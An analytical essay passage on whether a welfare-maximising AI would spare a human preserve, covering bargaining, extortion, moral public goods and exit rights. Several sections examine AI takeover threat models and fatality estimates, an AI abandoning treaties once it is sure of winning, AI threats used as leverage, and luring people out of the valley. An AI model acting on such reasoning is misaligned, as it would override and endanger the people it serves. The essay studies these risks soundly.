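| Far to mundane, near to exotic | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything to exotic | 101 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping near for far raises each side's score from 50.5 to 100, only 1 short of what it would get by taking everything. *Stratified Utopia* notes that two standard theories of bargaining select this division. Nash's theory selects the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, which here is 49.5 × 49.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky theory gives each side the same proportion of the most it could gain.

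For an AI that maximises total welfare, the exchange could be much more attractive than in the example. If it would otherwise get only half of 10²² reachable stars, it could gain the other 5 × 10²¹ by giving up its half of the Solar System.

But the result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. If the AI could take everything, its disagreement point would be 101, and no agreement could offer it more. The humans could be left with almost nothing and be willing to accept any terms, but the AI would have no reason to propose any.

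### How likely is a division of this kind?

*Stratified Utopia* describes a possible universe arranged in shells around Earth. The innermost shell resembles our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. People in the next shells live for centuries, those further out have mechanical bodies, and those beyond them live in simulations. The outermost shells hold beings that exist to maximise welfare and, past them, stranger arrangements of matter that may not feel anything. The farmers would live near the middle, and barriers might keep them from learning about the other shells.

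The essay gives this future a probability of about 5 per cent, on the basis of four premises:

- Resources go to whoever values them most (75 per cent).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens (50 per cent).
- The two still want different resources at that time (45 per cent).
- The division lasts (30 per cent).

These probabilities multiply to 5.06 per cent. The author calls the multiplication naive and says that further thought could easily change the figures. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. The premises may also not be independent, since a side that kept comparable influence would probably be better at defending its share.

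The first premise looks optimistic. *Stratified Utopia* argues that markets, negotiations and wars would all tend to give resources to those who value them most, because each side would fight hardest for what it wants most. One reader thinks the winner of any war would instead take everything. This seems more plausible if the winner is an AI that values every star, since after defeating the humans elsewhere it would have little reason to leave them the Solar System.

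If an AI that maximises total welfare seized control of the world, the second premise would be false. The essay's 5 per cent estimate is therefore for a future in which several kinds of values still have power. The chance of a preserve would presumably be much lower after such a seizure.

The third premise has some solid support. A Muslim who cares about Mecca cannot replace it with somewhere in another galaxy, and the farmers feel much the same about their valley. But many people want what their neighbours have, or a little more, and competition for status could lead them to claim galaxies they would not otherwise want. An AI assistant told to make its owner as much money as possible might also claim galaxies on the owner's behalf.

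Attachment to particular places can also make agreement harder. The author gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple and others would mourn if rebuilding it destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Adding 20 billion galaxies would not create a second Temple Mount. Ord's coin toss or compensation might help in principle, but many believers would find either insulting. Other disagreements are about whole ways of life. The reader who objected to the essay's account of war also imagines one person who thinks wild nature is full of horrific suffering and another who thinks life under AI management is torture. Neither would be content to leave the other alone on a distant planet.

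The universe could also be divided by time. Humans might have Earth for the first million years and then hand it over to whoever would use it to produce welfare. The AI would give up less welfare this way than with a permanent preserve, and people now alive might not mind much. *Stratified Utopia* argues for dividing by space instead, because under a lease somebody would eventually have to tell the farmers' descendants that it had ended. People can want their home to last forever without wanting it to be any larger.

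### When people want more stars

The last column of the table shows the case where both sides value distant resources in the same way. Their scores always add up to 101, so any division that gives one side more than 50.5 gives the other side less, and there is nothing to gain from a deal. This is why Forethought doubts that trade would achieve much between views that are linear in resources and do not discount the future.

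The two sides could still gain by using the same matter for something they both value. Hedonists who want bliss and people who want wisdom might build a society that has both. If it achieved 90 per cent of what each side could get from the resources, both would score about 91 instead of 50.5. But when each side has a very specific idea of what is best, a combination is unlikely to do nearly as well for either. A village of hay farmers, for example, would produce much less pleasure than hedonium made from the same matter.

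Similar values can make trade harder. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Claudia can probably gain more by trading with either of them than Annie and Bob can by trading with each other. Likewise, an AI that aimed to maximise pleasure might trade more easily with the farmers than with another AI that had a different theory of which experiences were most pleasant.

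So it matters a lot whether people would stay satisfied with a little. Once people have more food, space and comfort than they can use, they may turn to desires with no natural limit. Someone might want as many blissful copies of himself as possible, or ever more shrines to himself. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand had altruistic aims, such people would make up only about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear desires. Total utilitarians might then face many rivals for the stars who cared about no one's welfare but their own.

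People may therefore be more willing to trade away distant galaxies now than they will be later. If they bargained while they were still fairly poor, they might get nearly everything they wanted from a small share of nearby resources. An AI that wanted the distant galaxies would have a reason to offer such a deal early, before people came to want them too.

### Threats

Bargaining can also make the world worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob could refuse an ordinary trade and be no worse off than if he had never met her, but this threat leaves him worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Forethought warns that such threats could destroy much of what different groups would otherwise gain by dealing with one another.

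An AI that maximised total welfare would be an obvious target for extortion. Anyone with enough computers could threaten to fill them with suffering minds unless the AI gave up some galaxies. Carrying out even a few of these threats could be disastrous if suffering takes little matter to produce. For example, if a given amount of matter can produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, using one-eleventh of the universe to carry out threats would cancel out all the happiness in the rest.

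The AI could also make threats itself. It might tell people that it will clear the valley unless they give up their galaxies. If clearing the valley would raise total welfare anyway, the AI is only telling them the disagreement point. But if clearing it would provoke a war that lowered total welfare, and the AI says it will clear the valley only to win concessions, it is making a threat. The farmers might be unable to tell the two cases apart.

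Paying off threats can encourage more of them. Ord describes a man who does not care about animals and starts eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord thinks people would stop offering payment if they saw that it was making things worse. That may be enough to stop opportunistic meat-eaters, but the victim of a serious threat might not be able to end it just by refusing to pay.

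A legal system could forbid threats, though Forethought isn't sure that every group would accept such a system or that it would last. Threats have received little public study, partly because writing about them might make them more likely. If societies could prevent threats, Forethought thinks compromise could produce a future that is nearly ideal on every kind of view it considers except the linear ones. Total utilitarianism is linear, so the AI might still lose most of what it wanted to rivals who also wanted galaxies.

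### Pooling separate shares

The gains from trade look different when many people own the galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) describes a case in which a million people each own one. Each can use it to run simulations of himself or to create "consensium", the paper's term for something that everyone values, such as civilisations full of happy people. Each owner values his own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium and sees almost no value in anyone else's simulations.

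Suppose one galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each person. If everyone runs simulations of themselves, each person gets 1,000. If everyone creates consensium instead, each person gets 1,000,000, because they also value the consensium that others create. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become any less selfish.

Consensium is a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Milton Friedman made a similar point about poverty in 1962. If the sight of poverty distresses me, I benefit when somebody relieves it, whoever pays. I might therefore be willing to pay my share if everybody else did, but not otherwise.

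In the galaxy example, an owner who ran simulations of himself while the other 999,999 created consensium would get 1,000,999, so every owner is tempted to leave the consensium to the others. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent negotiators would solve this through voluntary contracts but now thinks the problem is surprisingly hard to escape. An owner might alter his own mind so that he no longer valued consensium and had no reason to help create it. Governments usually deal with this kind of problem by taxing people, and Forethought favours distributing power widely under a government that can tax. A single ruler with the same desires would have no partners, so he would just simulate himself.

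Some philosophers think that a person's choice can be evidence of what similar people elsewhere in the universe will choose, even if they can never communicate. Somebody who accepted this might create consensium, assuming that countless others would do the same. She would not be tempted to free-ride, since keeping her galaxy for herself would be evidence that they had kept theirs. But this works only if she accepts a disputed theory of rational choice and if distant strangers think as she does.

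Pooling might not happen even where taxes could enforce it. People today rarely give much more to charity when they learn that charities do more good per pound than they had thought. If future people also set aside a fixed fraction of their wealth for shared goals, they would not spend more because a deal made those goals cheaper. People with no shared goals would have no reason to pool their shares.

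This could help an aggregate-welfare AI, because if people's shared goal was happy civilisations, they might voluntarily devote much of their territory to welfare without the AI displacing anybody. But Forethought lists "people living according to their own culture" among the things a person might value for reasons others don't share. A galaxy full of hay farmers is therefore the kind of project its owner would give up in exchange for consensium, the goods that people value in common.

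The farmers' basic needs would be safer, but spending on them could still fall. In another of Forethought's examples, ten billion people have $10,000 each. Acting alone, each person spends $400 on basic goods such as food and shelter and the rest on simulations of himself. When they coordinate, each spends only $100 on basic goods and $9,900 on consensium, because every dollar he contributes now produces ten billion dollars' worth of it. These people are better off by their own standards, but a farmer who cared nothing for consensium would pay the tax and get nothing he values in return.

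People might instead pool their shares to protect places like the valley. If billions of people each cared a little about the survival of old ways of life, they could together fund a preserve that none of them would fund alone. A smaller group with stronger feelings might do the same. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots on something he values highly than with ten billion people on something he values a hundredth as much. The farmers might find enough allies among other religious communities. Forethought would be disappointed if people used their combined wealth to leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which it thinks have no value. But a farming valley needs much less space and, unlike those preserves, has people living in it.

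## Whether a more powerful AI would keep its side, and what a guarantee would cost

People can win a preserve by bargaining only while the AI gains from the bargain. Suppose the AI would win a war for the reachable universe with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *c* of the welfare at stake. The AI can expect *p* − *c* of the total if it fights, and gets 1 − *s* if it leaves humans a share *s*. It does better by agreeing whenever *s* is less than (1 − *p*) + *c*, which is the surplus the two sides can divide.

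With evenly matched sides, the surplus is at least half of everything. If war would cause no losses and the AI is 99.9999 per cent sure of winning, the surplus falls to a millionth, which is still 20,000 galaxies on Ord's count of 20 billion. It disappears only when the AI is certain to win without losses. The AI can then get its best possible outcome without an agreement, and people have nothing to offer because it can take whatever they own.

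An AI that signs a treaty while *p* is 0.5 may therefore have no reason to keep it once *p* reaches 1. Rewarding the AI for cooperating has the same weakness. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs the inexpensive things they want, but concedes that there would still be a high risk of AIs vastly more powerful than humanity taking control. An aggregate-welfare AI would be a poor candidate for this approach anyway, because it wants every star.

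Weak parties also do badly under a bargain that everyone keeps. Shulman and Bostrom consider weighting each party's interests by its bargaining power. This would stop super-beneficiaries from claiming more than they could win, but it comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to anyone who wants to help the weak for their own sake. The farmers have almost no bargaining power, so they would need such help.

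### A sliver of sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance quickly argue that the Solar System is so large that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replies that Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and that an AI collecting all the rest would still gain slightly by taking that fraction. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but won't send you.

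Readers argued about the comparison under a repost of the essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). One noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Others answered that he picks the causes, and that nobody has explained why an AI would pick us. Another reader changed the example so that Arnault seizes a company you founded, which earns $77 a year, and builds it into one earning $170 billion. You then ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. This is closer to the farmers' position, because they want to keep something they already have. But we expect Arnault to agree out of pity or obligation, and an AI might feel neither.

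Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with some fondness for life on Earth would leave the gap. He points out that people would not then need a large Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everybody alive, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

He also rejects the hope that trade would protect us. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they swap, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the law assumes that the Sylvanians go on living. If Freedonia could use their land to produce more than they offer in trade, it would gain by taking the land. Similarly, horses could still pull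 carts after cars were invented, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

One reader who disagreed pointed out that workers trade with billionaires, and that countries with almost no army survive next to powerful ones, because war usually costs more than trade. AIs will also be developed under existing laws and will be able to sign contracts. Another reader replied that once AIs produce everything and humans live on dividends or taxes, the AIs need only agree among themselves to stop paying. The first argument is convincing as long as AIs depend on human courts. After that, AIs could keep property law among themselves and exclude humans from it, as many human societies have excluded slaves and conquered peoples.

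A reader also mentioned HexHex, a program trained to play the board game Hex, which takes longer than necessary to finish a game once a win is certain. The delay doesn't lower its score, which cannot rise above that of a certain win. An aggregate-welfare AI could always raise its score by running one more happy mind, so the example gives little reason to expect a superintelligence with that goal to slow down too.

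### How far a little concern would go

Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI wholly indifferent to people would take the Sun's energy and also burn the biosphere for energy, since it need not choose between them. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that the outcome depends on whether the AI is wholly indifferent to human survival. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that sparing them would delay it by closer to a month than a year. (If three galaxies out of 20 billion pass out of reach each year, a month's delay loses one part in 80 billion, which is within that range.) With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide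 whether the AI spared them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting nature, sparing people they hardly care about and respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack every such preference.

Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. AIs fighting one another might be unable to risk even a few days' delay, and a weak AI might kill people to win.

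In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers AIs that seize power against their developers' intentions. He guesses that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive in about 85 per cent of cases. In about a fifth of those cases the motive would fail, because the AI was impatient, was racing against others or never got round to such a minor goal. Adding deaths from the takeover itself, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that such a takeover would lead to human extinction. He calls these guesses low-effort. A sceptical reader put the chance that AIs would have even a slight motive to keep humans alive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

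Even if the farmers survived, they might lose their way of life. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but running people as software might take only a trillionth. Soares says that an AI with a slight fondness for something like humans might keep an improved copy instead. He thinks that making an AI care about us even a little, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as making it care properly.

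An aggregate-welfare AI cares about human welfare, but in a different way from the AIs Christiano had in mind, so it may not be safer. We can write a slightly kind AI's goal as *R* + *εS*, where *R* is the fraction of the universe it uses for its own purposes, *S* is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't, and *ε* is a small number. It spares humans if doing so would reduce *R* by less than *ε*. If *ε* is a millionth and sparing humans would reduce *R* by a billionth, *ε* is a thousand times larger than it needs to be for humans to survive.

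The aggregate-welfare AI has no *ε*. Human survival matters to it only through the welfare in human lives, and on the earlier figures Earth could support ten billion human lives a century or 5 × 10¹⁵ digital ones. The AI cares about each farmer exactly as much as it cares about each digital mind, which may be far more than a slightly kind AI cares about anybody. It still clears the valley, because the digital minds would have more welfare in total.

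The AI would also have to count killing as bad in itself, which an AI that maximises total welfare does not. Greenblatt's sceptical reader imagines an AI that does. It loses 1 point for each living human it kills, gains 10 for giving humans a star and gains 1,000 for using the star itself. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would not give those people even one.

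The aggregate-welfare AI would still destroy the valley only for a gain larger than the welfare lost, while an indifferent AI would destroy it for any gain at all. But such a gain would be easy to find if digital minds are as efficient as Bostrom's figures imply. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a patch of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. At that rate, burning the whole biosphere would yield about ten days of Earth's sunlight, which could run digital minds for about 140 trillion years of life in total, several hundred times the years that ten billion people have left. The two AIs would differ more in how they treated people along the way. The aggregate-welfare AI would avoid causing pain unless doing so produced a larger gain in welfare elsewhere, and it would change its mind if it learned that machines feel nothing.

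### Making a majority that wants to keep the agreement

The policy that leaves humans 0.01 per cent of all resources looks attractive in advance. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is to stop one side from trampling the other afterwards, when digital minds vastly outnumber humans and think faster. Democracy alone would not protect the farmers, because a digital majority could vote to change the tax system and property law.

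The proposed remedy is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and will design later minds to want the same. If welfare includes getting what one wants, this could give an AI that maximises total welfare a reason to keep the preserve. Sparing Earth means forgoing 5 × 10¹⁵ digital lives a century. If 10⁴⁷ digital minds want Earth to survive, the AI breaks even when satisfying that wish improves each of their lives by 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. But an AI free to choose which minds to create would choose ones whose wishes it could satisfy without giving up any welfare elsewhere. So people would have to create the majority before the AI could make that choice.

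The wish would also have to survive every redesign. If each new generation of minds had a one in a thousand chance of dropping it, its chance of lasting a thousand generations would be only 37 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the arrangement would be fair to the new minds. They suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Some restrictions on digital minds might be consistent with this principle, since humans in a similar position would face them too. If people could use a machine to have a baby every few minutes, governments would limit how many they had. If people could copy themselves, a person and their copies might have to share one vote. Privileges for humans might also be acceptable, since many people already support costly protection for the elderly, the disabled, white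 rhinos and the British royal family.

Shulman and Bostrom are less comfortable with engineering a mind to consent. Parents teach their children to respect tradition, but many people would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to guarantee that respect, because this would bypass the child's own judgement. Digital minds differ in two ways, though Shulman and Bostrom do not claim that these differences settle the matter. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and there may be no natural set that could be left unchanged. The programmer might also add a mild respect for humans that did not conflict with the mind's other wishes, whereas an engineered child might feel guilty or thwarted.

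The farmers should be wary of a general permission to engineer consent. If it were acceptable to make minds that approved of whatever their makers preferred, an AI could make the next generation of farmers approve of leaving the valley. There is some reason to treat the cases differently, since a designed mind has no natural starting point, while the farmers' children would have had their own loyalties if the AI had not interfered.

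### Rules from elsewhere in the universe

Even an AI with no rivals on Earth might not be the most powerful being in existence. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whoever has the most influence on the largest scale. It might consist of advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Its members might have norms, as countries do, and newcomers might have reasons to respect them.

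Some of those reasons are moral. A traveller sharing a sleeping compartment should perhaps leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Bostrom thinks new superintelligences should approach the host with humility, and that arriving with a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong.

An aggregate-welfare AI would care more about the practical reasons, such as the risk that a stronger civilisation might punish an AI that had destroyed its makers. Earth and its sunlight make up about 5 × 10⁻³² of the reachable universe, so the AI should spare them if doing so raises its chance of keeping the rest by more than that. Almost any possibility, however remote, would meet that threshold. But equally remote possibilities count against sparing Earth, since a stronger civilisation might instead reward the AI for using Earth more productively. The AI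 would have to judge which kind of civilisation was more likely.

We also don't know what the norms would require. Bostrom imagines that the host might give one vote to each civilisation, one to each joule of free energy, or extra votes to older civilisations. The farmers would do very badly if votes depended on energy. Bostrom also warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be selfish and unwise. So a cosmic host would give the AI a reason to be cautious, but the host might not want it to leave anything to humans.

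### Territory is cheap, but assurance may not be

Bostrom observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that maximises expected welfare would value the two equally. People therefore care a great deal about a guarantee and rather little about extra territory. The AI would have to make very different sacrifices to provide them. To grant territory, it would give up the welfare it could have produced inside the preserve, while to provide a guarantee, it would give up whatever was needed elsewhere to make the preserve secure.

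Suppose a safeguard for humans would lower the chance of a universe filled with happy minds from 50 per cent to 49 per cent. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, the expected loss is 200 million galaxies. The table compares this safeguard with other concessions, using Ord's estimate that three galaxies pass out of reach each year.

| Concession | Expected loss in galaxies |
|---|---|
| Earth and its sunlight | A billion-trillionth |
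| The Milky Way | 1 |
| A six-month delay | 1.5 |
| A century's delay | 300 |
| A safeguard that lowers the chance of a happy universe by 1 percentage point | 200 million |
| A safeguard that lowers it by 20 percentage points | 4 billion |

A safeguard need not lower the chance of a happy universe. One commenter on Soares's post suggested giving every human several superintelligent guards, and thought that running them would not take much more energy than keeping the human alive. A safeguard might even raise the chance, for instance by stopping the AI from filling galaxies with machines that feel nothing. The large sacrifices come from safeguards that protect humans by limiting what anyone can do with the rest of the universe.

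Bostrom compares two six-month pauses in AI development that show how much the form of a safeguard matters. In one, a developer with a year's lead waits to check its safety systems. In the other, campaigners persuade governments to ban work on advanced AI everywhere. He thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, because attitudes might harden and the agencies enforcing it might grow. Each pause would lose 1.5 galaxies through delay. But if a happy universe depended on having a superintelligence, and the ban also raised the chance of never building one by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about 200 million galaxies.

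The safeguard that loses the most value might be a permanent human veto. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares people who might use one to "NIMBYs" ("not in my back yard"), residents who oppose new housing near their homes. People already alive might want to keep the universe uncrowded. New housing at least has developers and would-be buyers to argue for it, but the people who would live in new galaxies don't exist yet and have no vote. On the total view, people who used the veto this way could lose most of the value of the future while living in a utopia.

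A commenter on that essay doubted that people would block expansion out of selfishness, since the Milky Way alone could give everybody alive a solar system. They might instead block it because they find an untouched universe more beautiful than one packed with happy minds. The farmers might well agree, but their way of life needs only the valley. If they asked for protection at home and claimed no say over other galaxies, granting their request would sacrifice much less welfare than blocking expansion.

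### Would utilitarians pay for human survival?

According to a September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, reserving a small part of the universe for humans does not remove the danger from utilitarians, because nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee both the preserve and the happy universe. In its example, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians inside AI companies might regard the result as a "lock-in" that sacrifices too much future welfare, and might release AIs able to take control.

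The essay is right about what total utilitarianism implies if the choice is that stark. Earth holds ten billion human lives a century, while the reachable universe could hold 10⁴⁷ digital ones. On those figures, the theory implies that it would be right to accept the certain extinction of humanity in return for a one in 10³⁶ increase in the chance of filling the universe with happy minds.

But the vote creates such a choice only if it is hard to reverse. A century of human control would mean losing about 300 galaxies, and a total utilitarian should welcome it if it raised the probability of a happy universe by more than about one in 67 million. A vote that bound people forever could mean the loss of billions of galaxies. The essay's scenario does not distinguish between a temporary vote and a permanent one, although the same person could support the first and try to defeat the second.

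Some people do make public arguments similar to those the essay warns about. A commenter on *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* wrote that total utilitarians should worry less about AI disempowering humanity than about losing a large future civilisation, which the AIs would presumably go on to build, so on their view slowing AI down might be a mistake. Another commenter replied that a large civilisation is worth little to a utilitarian unless somebody in it cares about producing happiness, and that humans are more likely than AIs to care about that. The first commenter answered that some AIs might be utilitarians, just as some humans are. So people who reason from total utilitarianism can disagree about whether to want humans to stay in control.

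The essay has much weaker evidence about what people in AI companies believe. Its only figures for the industry are two estimates by Andrew Critch. He estimates that 10 per cent are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and 5 per cent because AI will be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers reports no survey behind either number. The 10 per cent need not be total utilitarians, since someone could think AIs morally superior for being wiser or more honest.

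The rest of the essay's evidence is mostly friendships, marriages and careers that connect staff at Anthropic and other companies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These ties may show where people got their ideas, but they don't show that anyone would sacrifice humanity for a larger sum of welfare. The essay also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but it acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

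Employees' beliefs are also distinct from their models' values. The essay does not quote any company's statement of the values it wants its models to have. Such a statement would be more direct evidence, particularly if it included an instruction to maximise something or to override people who wanted to switch the model off. It would not be conclusive, because training might produce a model with other values.

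The essay proposes that the US government block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research itself, and that developers give AIs something closer to common-sense morality, such as Hendrycks's Eigenism. For now, even a total utilitarian has reasons to want people in control, because nobody knows whether machines can be happy or how to make an AI that reliably cares. The outcome the essay warns of would become more plausible if researchers solved both problems, since a total utilitarian might then see human control as a risk to the rest of the universe and think its only benefit was keeping humans safe.

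## What could be allowed inside a region set aside for humans

Any agreement to set a region aside for humans needs some rules about what happens inside it. An AI could leave the farmers their valley, as promised, and still end their way of life by stopping them from praying before dawn. But an AI that forbade nothing would have to tolerate whatever people did in the region, including cruelty to their own children.

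Baum and Owe's plan, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, leaves three questions open: where to draw the boundary around Earth, what to maximise beyond it, and what to do inside it. About life inside, they mainly say that preservation allows change. Conditions must stay within some range, and humanity may change as long as it does not die out.

They also ask why the two sides should live apart. Superior beings might enjoy having humans around as pets or historical specimens, and humans might welcome help with their problems. Baum and Owe are sceptical of mixing, because they see little value in preserving Earth's life without Earth, and beings who liked human pets might like a whole planet of wildlife even more. The farmers have another reason to want distance, since it is hard to keep cutting hay by hand next to somebody who could bring in the whole crop in a minute.

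Separation also hedges against an AI misunderstanding its goal. An AI told to maximise happiness might fill the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, but Earth would still be there. This is a good reason for people to want separation, since they dread losing everything, but it would hardly sway an aggregate-welfare AI, which gives no special weight to avoiding total loss. Baum and Owe concede in a footnote that the boundary itself might fail. An AI that had confused smiley faces with happiness might also misunderstand what counts as Earth.

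Some variants of the plan divide space further. In a "pienary", each slice of the cosmos is optimised for a different moral view, while Earth stays as politically divided as it is now. "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese" leaves holes around other inhabited or especially valuable places, so that humanity does not repeat in space what colonisers did to Indigenous peoples on Earth. A third variant deals with an AI that discovers better methods as it spreads outwards, which would make the beings it created first out of date. Baum and Owe suggest leaving those beings alone and using the new methods only further out. If the early beings cared about their own survival, they might support the farmers' claim to a preserve, since they would one day need the same protection.

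### The right to leave

Robert Nozick, who invented the utility monster, also wrote about how communities with different ideals could live side by side. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought it enormously unlikely that anyone could design the ideal society in advance, even if a single ideal existed. He proposed a framework in which people could start whatever communities they like, including very illiberal ones. A minimal state would stop the communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave.

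Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, bases a theory of the free society on freedom of association. He compares society to a sea and its communities to islands, each with its own rules. Most liberals would agree that people must be free to join and leave groups, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking this sufficient, as Norton (2021) points out in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*. Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, who lives as a wife and mother in her village and has never rejected that life. He counts her as free even if she does not know that she could leave.

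Baccarini and Perhat (2021) respond in *Living According to Conscience* with the example of Meliha, who hates her life in a similar village and stays only because she has never heard of anywhere else. Nobody forces her to stay, but she is plainly not living by her own conscience. Even if she learned of other places, she might not survive the journey or know how to live when she arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* summarises the political theorist William Galston's four conditions for a meaningful right to leave. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be fit to take part in another kind of life.

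If everything outside the preserve is hedonium, a girl who leaves the valley can only move to another human community within the preserve. If there are no others, she can't use her right to leave. So the preserve would have to contain many different communities, with some spare land for people who want to start new ones.

Leaving is also a poor remedy for somebody who loves most of what she would leave. Political theorists call such people internal minorities, or minorities within minorities. Susan Moller Okin, in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), considered whether women in restrictive groups have a realistic chance of leaving, and also suggested giving them a real voice in how their families and cultures are run. If a farmer's daughter wants to keep the day of rest and speak at the village meeting, the right to speak there would help her more than a way to leave. But somebody would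 have to make the meeting listen to her, which means an outsider would be setting rules for the village.

Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, objects to requiring minorities to reform themselves before they are given group rights. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to change how boys at school treated them. Many French feminists, he writes, missed these reasons and saw only a symbol of subordination. An AI might be more perceptive, but if it wanted the valley's sunlight, it would benefit from finding reasons to condemn the village.

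An AI that maximises total welfare would also gain from generous exit rights. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas objected to Nozick that a state which protects the right to leave has to decide how easy leaving should be. The AI would make it very easy. It could offer every eighteen-year-old in the valley a thousand years of bliss, and when the last one accepted, it could take the land without having forced anybody. The farmers would therefore need a limit on recruitment as well as a right to leave.

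### Children, animals and new minds

Suppose the people of a neighbouring valley refuse medicine and let God decide which sick children live. Under non-interference, some of these children die of infections that a doctor could cure in a week. Kukathas accepts such results. He admits that his system would leave children "at the mercy of their groups", but he is more afraid of giving a state the authority to settle moral questions on which groups disagree.

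A two-year-old cannot use a right to leave. Nozick wrote that somebody must ensure that children learn about the alternatives, but he did not say how. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* suggests that badly educated children could sue their parents once they grow up, which would avoid giving the state control of schools. That might work for bad schooling, but it would not help a child who dies of pneumonia before growing up.

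This leaves a minimum standard, which some would say imposes an outsider's preference for health. Baccarini and Perhat borrow a reply from the political philosopher Brian Barry's discussion of the Indian goddess Sittala Devi. People prayed to her for protection from smallpox, so she lost her purpose when vaccination ended the disease. Some critics mourned the loss and blamed a Western habit of ranking health above sickness. But her worshippers had wanted to avoid smallpox. The reply is convincing about them, but not about parents who believe God asks them to refuse medical care for their children. Anyone who supports treating those children should admit that it overrides the parents' conscience.

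If the standard required the best treatment available, it would abolish ordinary human life. In the innermost shell of *Stratified Utopia*, people live much as we do, while those further out live for centuries. If the AI knew how to give every child 800 years of life, all the parents in the innermost shell would be refusing medicine for their children. A more modest standard would require only enough medicine to keep children alive and healthy until they could decide about further treatment for themselves.

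The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this kind of aim an "open future" and applied it to education. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and critics argue that this closed off too many of the children's options. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that China defends its ban on under-18s entering mosques in Xinjiang partly as a way to keep young Uighurs' futures open. A guardian who disliked the farmers could use the same aim to justify ending their religion in one generation.

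Animals raise a different problem. Suppose a community keeps hens in cages so small that they are in pain all their lives. A liberal archipelago would protect freedom of conscience and the right to leave, but hens have no conscience and cannot use a right to leave, so non-interference would leave them with no protection. Yet Baum and Owe intend the preserve for other Earth life as well as for humans, and they think it wrong to favour any species just for being that species. *Stratified Utopia* also excludes factory farming from its innermost shell, so even that fairly permissive plan has a minimum standard.

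A rule against causing animals pain is hard to limit to people, because foxes cause pain too. If the rule covered all animal suffering, the AI would have to redesign the fox or remove the rabbits, and little wild nature would be left to preserve. A rule that covered only what people do to animals would avoid this, but total welfare doesn't justify that limit, since a rabbit's pain counts the same whoever causes it. To justify it, we would have to say that people are responsible for their own cruelty in a way that nobody is responsible for the pain a fox causes.

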